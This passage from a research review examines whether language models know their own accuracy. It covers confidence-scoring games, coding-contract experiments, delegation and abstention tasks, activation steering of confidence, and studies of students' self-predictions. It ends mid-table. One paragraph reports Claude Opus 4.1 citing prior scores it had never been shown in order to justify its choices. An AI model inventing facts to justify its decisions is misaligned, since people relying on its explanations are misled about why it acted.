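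The game usually moved the models' confidence closer to their average accuracy, but it did not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Without reasoning, AUROC rose in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, which had started only slightly above guessing, and fell in GPT-OSS-20B and o3-mini. With reasoning, adding the record lowered AUROC in every model except Gemma 3 27B.

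### Points or feedback

The game gives a model a reason to be honest, but the model also receives explicit feedback that it is overconfident. Either could lower its stated confidence. Fang and colleagues varied the reasoning, the number of rounds and the scoring rule, but they did not test a version that kept the feedback and removed the points, so their results don't directly separate the two effects.

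The comparison of scoring rules is still informative, because one of the rules rewards exaggeration. The 2025 version of the game used two-choice questions and confidence levels from 50% to 99%. Under its symmetric rule, an answer with 90% confidence gained 85 points if right and lost 85 if wrong, while one with 99% confidence gained or lost 99. This is like an even-odds bet, so a model that thinks its answer is more likely right than wrong should always choose the highest level. The symmetric rule is therefore not proper, although Fang and colleagues describe the game's rules as proper.

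The other rule in that version, which they call exponential, is logarithmic. At 90% confidence, it also gives 85 points for a right answer, but it takes away 232 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 564 points.

The symmetric rule lowered calibration error in all eight cases tested (two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on two question sets), by 0.074 on average. The logarithmic rule lowered it by 0.085. Models trying to maximize their points should have reported higher confidence under the symmetric rule, but Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on MMLU-Pro probably fell. It was probably about 91% before the symmetric game and must have been 82% or less afterward, given an accuracy of 25.9% and a calibration error of 0.564.

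REHEARSE repeated the comparison with a symmetric rule in which points rise in proportion to confidence, and again found little difference. Calibration error was 0.002 to 0.027 lower with the logarithmic rule in four tests, which is small compared with the variation between samples.

The models were evidently not calculating which report would earn the most. They may have been following the verdicts, or the advice in the 2025 prompt to reflect their confidence honestly. Either behavior would produce the same improvement under both scoring rules.

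The small number of rounds needed also fits an explanation based on feedback. In the 2025 version, five questions produced much of the improvement, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on MMLU-Pro from 0.640 to 0.531, compared with 0.544 after 50 questions. Five questions are enough for a model to learn to lower its stated confidence, but hardly enough for it to learn which subjects it is weak in.

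Lowering confidence across the board would worsen calibration in a model that was already well calibrated, and this may have happened to GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K. With the plain prompt, it got 93.5% of the problems right and had a calibration error of 0.011. The game record alone raised that error to 0.049, although accuracy rose slightly. REHEARSE takes its game questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, so the model may have treated the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as trick questions too. The error did not rise in the same way when the model could also reason step by step.

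MIRROR's betting result is compatible with what happened in the credence game, although the two seem to conflict. Wang reports that bets barely changed after feedback, but that measure compares bets on subjects related to the feedback with bets on unrelated subjects. A model that lowered all its bets equally would therefore show no change.

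## Paid contracts and the choice to delegate

In most of the betting and scoring experiments, a model has to write a percentage or a stake for an answer. These numbers may be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many expressions of confidence and doubt. A model might write "70% sure" because people often write that about similar questions, regardless of its own chance of being right.

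Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore adapts a method that psychologists use with animals, which can't describe their confidence in words. They give an animal problems of varying difficulty and let it skip some. If it mostly skips the ones it would have failed, it probably has some information about its own chances of success. Rats can also show confidence in a decision by waiting longer for a food reward. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour closely matches the confidence that humans and monkeys report.

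Choices are also an imperfect measure. They depend on the threshold for acting, and some carry no information. In *CogBattery* (2026), 15 of the 24 models that qualified for the analysis of a wagering task placed the same wager every time. Researchers therefore need many choices from each model and a separate record of which tasks it can do.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) compared models' predictions and choices with their actual performance. They first showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench test. Each model had to state the probability that it would solve a task in one attempt, without solving it. It attempted the task in a separate request. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before making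 its prediction.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at this distinction. Only the Claude models showed a trend. Newer and stronger versions were less overconfident and apparently better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

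This experiment involved no money, but its prompt included a warning that a model predicting success might have to solve the problem later, and that failing would then be "a very costly mistake". The warning gave models a reason to state low figures, but they were still overconfident. The experiment had no version without the warning, so it is unclear whether the warning had any effect.

### Nine contracts in a row

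In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor whose goal was to maximize profit. It could accept or decline each contract. Correct code earned an imaginary $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining earned nothing, so the answer threshold was 50%.

For each offer, the model gave its estimated probability of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code passed every test. It got no feedback on contracts it declined. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

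Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that none had. They built a nine-task sequence for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, choosing the tasks at random. They later replaced some tasks for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the set was built. Half of the tasks offered at each position were solvable, so accepting everything or declining everything would have earned $0 on average. Accepting only the solvable tasks would have earned an average of $0.50 per offer.

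Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be more selective, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its average stated probability of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate and stated probability changed little, and its profit stayed near zero. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also earned considerably more by the ninth contract, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

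No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Average predictions stayed above 50% even though half of the tasks were unsolvable. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar result from other tasks, where models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence based on past performance.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's higher profit does not mean that it became better at recognising tasks it could solve. Its AUROC did not improve. The average profit per offer is

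½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

Declining at random lowers both shares equally and leaves the profit at zero, so the model must have been declining mainly unsolvable tasks. But it could have done this using an ability it already had to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. For example, a model that estimates a 95% chance of success on solvable tasks and 85% on unsolvable ones accepts every task if its threshold is 50%, but accepts only the solvable ones if experience raises its threshold to 90%.

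The choice of tasks also limits what the profits can show. Either all the models or none of them could solve each task, so a model could do well by recognising what is hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own strengths.

### Rational choices and risk aversion

Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models made approximately rational choices given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. To test whether the choices were rational, they grouped the offers by the model's profit so far and looked within each group for the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fit such a threshold.

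They then used the thresholds to infer how much the models valued gains and losses. Let w be the profit so far, u(w) the value the model places on it, and p the threshold. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

Rearranging gives

p × (value of gaining a dollar) = (1 − p) × (value of not losing a dollar).

If the threshold p is 0.5, a dollar gained and a dollar lost matter equally, while at 0.8 the loss matters four times as much, which is strong risk aversion. By this calculation, every model was risk averse at every level of profit. That would explain how a small drop in stated confidence could cause a large drop in acceptance. With a threshold of 80%, a model that lowers many of its estimates from 85% to 75% would start declining those contracts.

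This is a lenient test of rationality. The payoffs never changed, so a model could pass with a stable threshold at almost any level, and a model that accepted everything would pass automatically. The researchers also checked that the models preferred more profit to less, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. RiskEval was stricter because each penalty implied a particular threshold, so its finding that choices did not follow stated confidence is compatible with this result.

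A threshold above 50% may not reflect a dislike of losses either. The prompt told models to decline any contract they were not confident about, which could raise the threshold by itself. Inflated estimates would also raise it. If a model writes 80% whenever its real chance of success is 50%, it maximizes profit by declining every contract it rates below 80%, yet it would look strongly risk averse in the calculation.

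The model also wrote its estimate and its decision on the same line, so it may have adjusted one to match the other. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoided this problem by collecting the two separately. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

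In four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence still predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For ratings on a labelled scale, the median difference in AUROC was 0.13. Token probabilities did not reliably predict the choice better than they predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer. If that is also true of the coding tasks, the models' estimates and decisions may have matched because both came from the same inclination to accept.

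*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports more favourable results for stated probabilities. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many responses, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. This does not contradict Kumaran's result, because a stated probability can summarise the belief that guides a model's behaviour without reliably indicating whether the model is right.

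### Differences besides the money

It is tempting to read the contracts as the first coding experiment with money added, but much else changed too.

| | Success predictions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 1,140 | Tasks that either every model or no model had solved |
| Stated consequences | Failure would be very costly | $1 gained or lost |
| Reply | A percentage | A percentage and a decision |
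| Feedback | None | Results of accepted contracts and total profit |
| Advice | Consider carefully | Decline if not confident, and treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence |

Comparing the two experiments therefore can't isolate the effect of the promised dollar. Comparing the first contract with the ninth can't either, because the payoffs were the same throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour changed because of its experience, perhaps helped by the advice on how to interpret it. As with promised tips, isolating the reward's effect would require the same tasks, feedback and advice with and without the money.

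The advice alone could have had a large effect. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) added a sentence of confidence or doubt, such as "I do not feel confident in my answer," to the end of a model's reasoning. The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool for help. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, tool calls were a median of 20.6 percentage points more common after doubt than after confidence. But only a median of 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, two points more than random selection would have achieved. Expressions of doubt can thus make a model seek help much more often without much improving its choice of when to seek it.

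In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 multi-step software problems and estimate their chance of success after each step. They told the models in the prompt that the evaluation concerned the accuracy of these estimates, not success at the task. All ten models were still overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others. The researchers did not test the models without the statement about accuracy, so it may have helped somewhat, but it was clearly not enough to make the estimates accurate.

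### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model either answers a question itself or passes it to a simulated teammate, rather than stating a probability. Its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, with no payment or penalty. Before the game, the prompt shows 50 other questions with the model's own earlier answers, and shows which questions the teammate got right. In the main version, it doesn't show which of the model's answers were right.

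A model's best strategy is to answer whenever it is more likely than its teammate to be right. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, a model that estimates its own chance at 30% should delegate. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions outside the game and could therefore check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

The 17 models included Claude Opus 4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 3 and GPT-5 without extended reasoning. Many showed some ability to choose which questions to answer, but the effect was weak. After allowing for signs of difficulty in the questions, the correlation between answering correctly outside the game and choosing to answer in the game never exceeded about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Few models showed the ability on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better.

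For some models, Ackerman could also use token probabilities to measure how uncertain they had been between the answer options. This uncertainty predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The first measure was therefore weak partly because the models' internal confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness, and partly because they make limited use of it.

Most models would have done better by having the better member of the team answer every question. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat that strategy, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Nearly all the OpenAI models' results showed a bias towards answering, and some models were very reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had got every earlier question right.

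When the prompt allowed more than a single-letter reply, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices. In one reply it said it had earlier scored 11 out of 50 and delegated, while in others it said it had scored 32 out of 50 and answered. It had received no information about its score, so it may have invented a figure to justify each decision, or invented the figure first and based the decision on it. In either case, the stated score would be poor evidence of what the model knew before it decided.

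### Reasoning and factual questions

An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, compared each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer with its accuracy on the whole set. Eight of 11 models did better on the questions they chose from GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, but only two did so on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. This would be surprising in people, who often know at once whether they remember a fact but may need to work on a science problem before they can judge their chances.

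The two sets also differ in format, since GPQA is multiple-choice and SimpleQA asks for short answers. Ackerman therefore made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had failed to improve on SimpleQA succeeded when they could see answer options, and results on GPQA got worse without them.

Besides self-knowledge, the gain in accuracy also depends on how often a model delegates and whether it changes its answers. GPT-4o delegated too rarely on the factual questions, while Grok 3 delegated too often. Models sometimes changed their answers in the game. A new guess is sometimes right on a four-option question, but almost always wrong when the answer is a name or date.

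The final paper measured how strongly correctness was related to the decision to answer, a measure that depends less on how often a model delegates. Across 17 models, this relationship did not differ significantly between reasoning and factual questions (p = 0.32) or between the two formats (p = 0.08). The early gap is therefore not good evidence that models know more about their reasoning than about their factual knowledge.

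### Controlling for signs of difficulty

A model could do fairly well in the Delegate Game by delegating any question that looks hard. To control for this, Ackerman recorded each question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters, and either its topic and answer type or its scientific field and human difficulty rating. Models that provided token probabilities also estimated how many college-educated people would get each question right.

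The analysis took the model's correctness and its decisions, removed the part of each that these cues could predict, and then checked whether the remainders were still related. Suppose a model gets most long questions wrong and delegates them all. Length alone can explain that pattern, so it adds nothing to the final correlation. If the model also delegates some short questions, and those are mainly the ones it gets wrong, length can't explain those choices, so they do contribute to the correlation.

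Some relationship remained in many models, but the cues often predicted decisions at least as well as correctness or token probabilities did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance, so the models were delegating the kinds of questions they were relatively good at. Several models did this with factual questions that had numerical answers.

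Two comparisons support using a choice instead of a direct question. When Ackerman asked models directly for their confidence, the ratings were mostly more closely related to the surface cues, and less closely related to the token probabilities, than the delegation decisions were. In a simpler game without a teammate, the model could pass or answer, gaining one point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. The results were broadly similar, but decisions followed the estimated difficulty for people more closely than in the Delegate Game. So the game with explicit points did not reveal more self-knowledge than the game with a teammate, although the two differed in other ways.

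A model might also delegate without separately assessing its chances of being correct, just because no answer option had a higher probability than the option to delegate. The effect was smaller but generally still present in a version where the model first chose only whether to answer.

Kadavath and colleagues worried that a model may have information about which questions are hard for language models in general but none specific to itself, and these controls do not rule that out. Questions that are hard for models are not always hard for people.

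Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for such specific knowledge by asking 20 models whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. After adjusting for overall ability, they found that when one model said yes to a problem and another said no, the one that said yes was hardly more likely to do better. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The study used yes-or-no statements, so it doesn't rule out that choices reveal more. The Delegate Game could test this directly by controlling for other models' results.

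### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a multiple-choice or short-answer question that it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong, and is asked for a different one. No points are at stake. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would normally answer and answer differently.

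Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. To measure this, researchers use a second prompt to tell the model that its earlier response was lost and ask it to choose again. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers under this neutral prompt and 50% in the game. The increase is 30 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.375. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

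A model could also change its answers more often because it picks options at random, picks implausible ones or becomes less certain in general. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. When these three models changed an answer, they tended to choose the option that originally had the second-highest token probability, as expected if they were avoiding their first choice.

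Success in this game did not correlate with success in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer and judging whether it is right seem to be separate abilities. Models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, whereas a model that could reliably anticipate its answers should find the most certain ones easiest to avoid. The prompt may therefore have worked partly by changing choices that were already close.

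## Whether confidence moves or only the decision to answer

The simplest account is that a model decides in two stages whether to answer. It estimates how likely its answer is to be right, then answers if that estimate is above a threshold. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long used this account for people and animals, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applies it to language models.

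Suppose a model is 70% confident in an answer and normally answers when its confidence is above 50%. A prompt then promises points for abstaining, and the model abstains. The promise may have raised the threshold to 80% and left confidence at 70%, or it may have lowered confidence to 40%. Counting abstentions can't distinguish these two cases. A promise could also change only the stated figure, so that the model writes "40%" but its internal signal stays at 70% and it still answers. A lower stated figure is therefore not enough to show that confidence fell.

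### Confidence before and after a way out

The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and added three wrong options to each, so that a model had to choose one of four answers. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and recorded the token probability of each chosen option. They then rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on another 1,000 questions. The prompt offered no way to abstain, so a decision about abstaining could not have influenced this measure of confidence.

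The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o had got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. Now it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, so it had abstained on a slightly larger share of the questions it would have got wrong than of those it would have got right.

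The researchers fitted a logistic rule, an S-shaped curve that turns confidence into a probability of abstaining. With C for GPT-4o's earlier confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest version is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.75 − 4.87C)).

The rule gives a 69% chance of abstaining when confidence is 0.4 and a 24% chance when it is 0.8. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor, including the question's difficulty, the question's general wording and topic, and how easily a search could retrieve relevant facts. But the rule fit the data loosely (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be perfect), so it leaves out much of what decided individual cases.

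The level of GPT-4o's threshold is also uncertain. By the formula above, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence is 56%. The paper puts this point at 77%, using a version of the rule that includes difficulty, but it also describes the effect of difficulty as marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a 21-point difference.

A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis, so their results cover only models that use the option to abstain.

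### Shifting the model's activations

Confidence might predict abstention without causing it. To test for a causal effect, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. This requires access to the model's activations, so they used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public.

They found the pattern by comparing Gemma's activations on two groups of 25 questions, all of which it had answered correctly. In one group, the best answer had a much higher token probability than the option to abstain, and in the other the two probabilities were close. The average difference in activations between the groups gave a "high confidence" direction, and reversing it gave a "low confidence" one.

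Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These effects are large given that the pattern the researchers added was at most 6% of the activations' usual size.

A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible mechanisms, attributed 67.1% of the change to a shift of probability between the real options and abstention, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that connects confidence to abstention. The researchers conclude that steering acts mainly on confidence, the first of the two stages.

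This division is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when the option to abstain was more probable than every real answer. The mediation analysis measured confidence by the change in the gap between those probabilities, so a close link with abstention was almost guaranteed. The researchers also used the gap to choose the questions from which they derived the steering pattern, and those questions all had correct answers. The pattern could therefore just as easily represent a readiness to answer as a belief that the answer is right. The experiment does establish that something inside Gemma that varies from question to question controls whether it abstains.

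### Thresholds in the prompt

In the last phase, the researchers put a threshold in the prompt and left the activations unchanged. They told the model to rate silently, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was correct. If the rating was above the threshold, the model should give the number of its answer. Otherwise it should reply "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, giving 11,000 decisions for GPT-4o.

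GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10 points of threshold, so it was not simply declining at random. Leaving out a small term for difficulty, the fitted rule is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = (T + 97.6 − 1.80C) / 31.0.

Here T is the threshold in the prompt and C is the confidence from the first phase, both in percent. If a model followed the instruction exactly, the brackets would contain T − C and a number close to zero would replace 31.0, because the model would switch sharply from answering to abstaining when T rose above C.

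GPT-4o is far from this ideal, but it does respond to the threshold. When its confidence is 80%, the rule gives a 24% chance of abstaining at a threshold of 10%, where the chance should be 0%, and an 80% chance at a threshold of 90%, where it should be 100%. At a confidence of 60% and a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o should always answer, but the rule gives it a 50% chance of abstaining.

The other models deviated in different ways. In the table, the weight on confidence multiplies C, the shift is the starting point of the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and the softness divides the expression in brackets.

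| Model | Abstention with no stated threshold | Weight on confidence | Shift | Softness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 |
| Exact compliance | – | 1 | 0 | near 0 |

DeepSeek answers too readily on questions of average difficulty, although the researchers single it out as close to the ideal. According to the published coefficients, when DeepSeek is 80% confident on such a question, it is equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 96%. The researchers base their judgment on its weight, which is near 1, and its shift, which is near 0. But that shift applies to questions with a difficulty score of zero, which GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs, and DeepSeek abstained less on easier questions, even at the same confidence.

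Gemma's result should also be given less weight, because Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt. They tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the chosen paraphrase was not unusual in producing frequent abstention.

### Why choices cannot separate the stages

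The researchers argue that a stated threshold changes the decision to answer and leaves confidence largely intact. Their evidence is that confidence from the first phase still predicted abstention at every threshold. In GPT-4o, adding that confidence to a rule based only on the threshold more than doubled the variation it explained, from 0.11 to 0.24.

However, the models gave those first answers before they saw any threshold, so the threshold could not have affected this measure. Suppose a strict threshold made GPT-4o 10 points less confident in every answer. Its earlier confidence would still rank the questions in the same order and predict abstention just as well. If the decision to abstain depends on T − C, lowering C by 10 has the same effect as raising T by 10, so we can't tell from the model's choices which happened. The researchers acknowledge that they can't exclude some effect on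 confidence.

Token probabilities measured under the threshold prompt do not show whether the model's confidence changed or only its decision to answer. In the researchers' measurements, the probability of the best real answer almost determined whether GPT-4o abstained, and the threshold added very little because the instruction had already changed the probabilities. Abstaining was one of the possible replies, labeled "5", so any probability it gained had to come from the others. A stated threshold or reward could therefore lower an answer's token probability without changing the model's belief about which answer is right.

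A better test would show the model the incentive but ask for its confidence separately from any option to abstain. RiskEval partly did this by showing the model the penalty and asking it to write its confidence as a number, which stayed flat. This is more direct evidence that a penalty doesn't change stated confidence than anything in the threshold experiment.

### What stated confidence adds

The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence. In a separate request after the first phase, they gave the model the question and its own answer, and had it choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, these ratings were worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

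| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Stated confidence improved predictions of abstention in every model, even when the prediction already used the token probability. This suggests that stated confidence is not just a noisy copy of the token probability. When GPT-4o was free to choose whether to abstain, adding stated confidence raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. For Gemma, stated confidence was a better predictor than the token probability. The gain was smaller when the prompt set a threshold, and in DeepSeek it almost vanished (from 0.151 to 0.152).

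So the models' choices to answer or abstain depended partly on something that is reflected in their stated confidence but not in the token probability, and that is only weakly related to whether the answer is right. In Gemma, activations just before the answer contained information about stated confidence that the token probability lacked, and information about the token probability that stated confidence lacked. The same activations were poor at identifying correct answers, with an AUROC of at most 0.59. The researchers found no sign that Gemma was using better knowledge of its errors to abstain without reporting it.

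### Where the stated figure comes from

A model could produce a confidence figure by reviewing its answer when someone asks, or it could form a judgement as it answers and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

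Steering at the line break nevertheless raised or lowered the rating. It worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 or so layers, while steering at the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. The researchers also copied activations at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, which lowered the second rating even though its question and answer were unchanged. When they blocked the last token from drawing directly on the question and answer, the rating changed no more often than in a control condition. Gemma seems to assess its answer right after giving it, store the result, and retrieve it when producing the rating.

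The stored judgement is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the position that produces the answer had no effect on the rating, but in the abstention study, steering at the corresponding position had a very large effect on Gemma's decision to abstain. The tasks and steering patterns differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an intervention could change the decision to abstain without changing the stated confidence.

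The position of a promise in the prompt therefore matters too. If a prompt mentions a reward only after the model has answered, the stored judgement already exists, and the reward can affect only how the model retrieves or reports it. In most experiments with stated rewards, the payoffs appear before the question, early enough to affect the judgement itself. None of the work on activations has tested either case.

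### A signal that already contains the decision

The two-stage account treats confidence as an input to the decision, but Kumaran's follow-up study suggests that the stated confidence already reflects part of that decision. In Gemma 4 31B, activations right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later keep its answer rather than abstain. The same activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Along the direction that best predicted the choice, the answers formed two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma later abstained.

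Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This analysis uses token probability as a proxy for the model's evidence about its answer, which works poorly for reasoning models because they resolve most of their uncertainty before writing the final answer. The reasoning models' stated confidence also predicted their later choice to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

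The follow-up also fixed a weakness in the earlier steering experiment. Kumaran built the steering direction from answers with high and low stated confidence, collected when the model had no option to abstain, and removed the part it shared with token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence still made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained anyway.

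A model's stated confidence and its decision to answer may both depend on how ready it is to commit, as they may have in the coding contracts. If so, a promised reward that makes the model more cautious could both lower its stated confidence and make it abstain more often, even if it had become no better at recognising its mistakes.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, attributes the gap between what models contain and what they state to a failure of readout. It cites tests in which internal activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on items where stated confidence was near chance. On this more hopeful reading, a prompt that improved the readout could improve self-assessment without giving the model any new information. Both readings may be right, since a stated confidence figure can leave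 out what the model knows about correctness and also include its readiness to commit.

### From instructions to rewards

In these experiments, researchers changed the models' instructions or activations but didn't promise them anything. The results show one way a stated reward could work, but not that any reward does work that way. An instruction can give the model a confidence threshold for answering, whereas a penalty for wrong answers requires the model to work out the threshold itself and treat the points as a reason to follow it. A model that compares its confidence with a stated threshold could therefore still ignore a penalty.

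The prompts may explain why the results of the threshold experiment differ from those of RiskEval, where decisions did not follow stated confidence. RiskEval's prompt gave only a penalty. The prompt in the threshold experiment gave a percentage, told the model to rate itself first, made abstaining one of five numbered replies, and presented it as a way to get expert help. Each of these differences makes it easier to abstain at the right time, but they are not enough for every model. The small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* barely used a stated threshold even when the prompt gave the probability of being right.

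The two studies also set different standards. The threshold experiment, like the coding contracts, allows any stable threshold, so a model would pass if it answered whenever its confidence was above 30%, whatever the penalty. Many of those answers would count as mistakes in RiskEval. A model's decisions can therefore depend on its confidence without being affected by the payoffs. GPT-4o does respond to the threshold, but it abstains far too often when the threshold is low. No one has yet run the two prompts on the same models, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from replacing a percentage with a penalty.

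## Rewards that people believe and rewards that models are trained on

If promising a model points in a prompt doesn't improve its self-assessment, the reason could be that nobody delivers the points, that the model lacks information about its own errors, or that it has this information but cannot turn it into an accurate figure. Comparing promised points with stronger rewards helps to separate these explanations. Stronger rewards include those offered to people, who can believe in them and want them, and those used in training, which change a model's weights whether or not the prompt mentions them.

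### Students who predicted their exam scores

Students usually expect higher exam scores than they get. Ruthig and Kroke (2024), in *Improving accuracy in predictions about future performance*, tried to correct this with bonus points. In their first study, 119 students in a psychology course predicted their score a week before an exam. The researchers promised one group two extra points if the prediction came within 5% of the actual score, and threatened another group with the loss of two points if it did not. They told both groups and a control group that accurate predictions are important, so the comparison separates the effect of the points from the effect of being told that accuracy matters.

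The points had no clear effect. Students overestimated their scores by an average of 1.91 points with the promised reward, 3.57 with the threat and 3.18 with neither, and differences of this size would often arise by chance (p = .61). The threatened group became more accurate than it had been a month before the exam, but it was still no more accurate than the control group.

In the second study, 102 students from three courses predicted their scores on a second exam, and the researchers varied the size of the promised bonus. Each prediction in the table is the sum of the published averages for the other two columns.

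| Promised bonus | Predicted score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.70 | 83.89 | 4.81 |
| 2 points | 87.72 | 87.45 | 0.27 |
| 5 points | 87.97 | 86.32 | 1.65 |

The two-point group overestimated significantly less than the control group (p = .011), but the five-point group did not (p = .071). Ruthig and Kroke suggest that five points may have seemed too good to be true. They did not ask the students whether they believed the offer, and the results for two and five points are so close that the two offers may have had the same effect.

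The promise seems to have hardly changed the predictions, which differed by about one point between groups. The exam scores differed by more than three points, so the two-point group was more accurate mainly because it did better on the exam. Hope of a bonus can't explain the better scores, because in both studies the researchers told the students right after they made their predictions that there would be no bonus or deduction. Making a careful prediction may have led some students to study more, or the small groups may have differed by chance.

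### Paying people to predict their memory

*Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) reports two experiments, with 128 and 129 people. Each person saw 60 German nouns for three seconds each and, after each word, stated their chance of recalling it later. Everyone earned real money for the words they recalled, and about half could also gain or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction.

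| | Experiment 1, predictions unpaid | Experiment 1, paid | Experiment 2, predictions unpaid | Experiment 2, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
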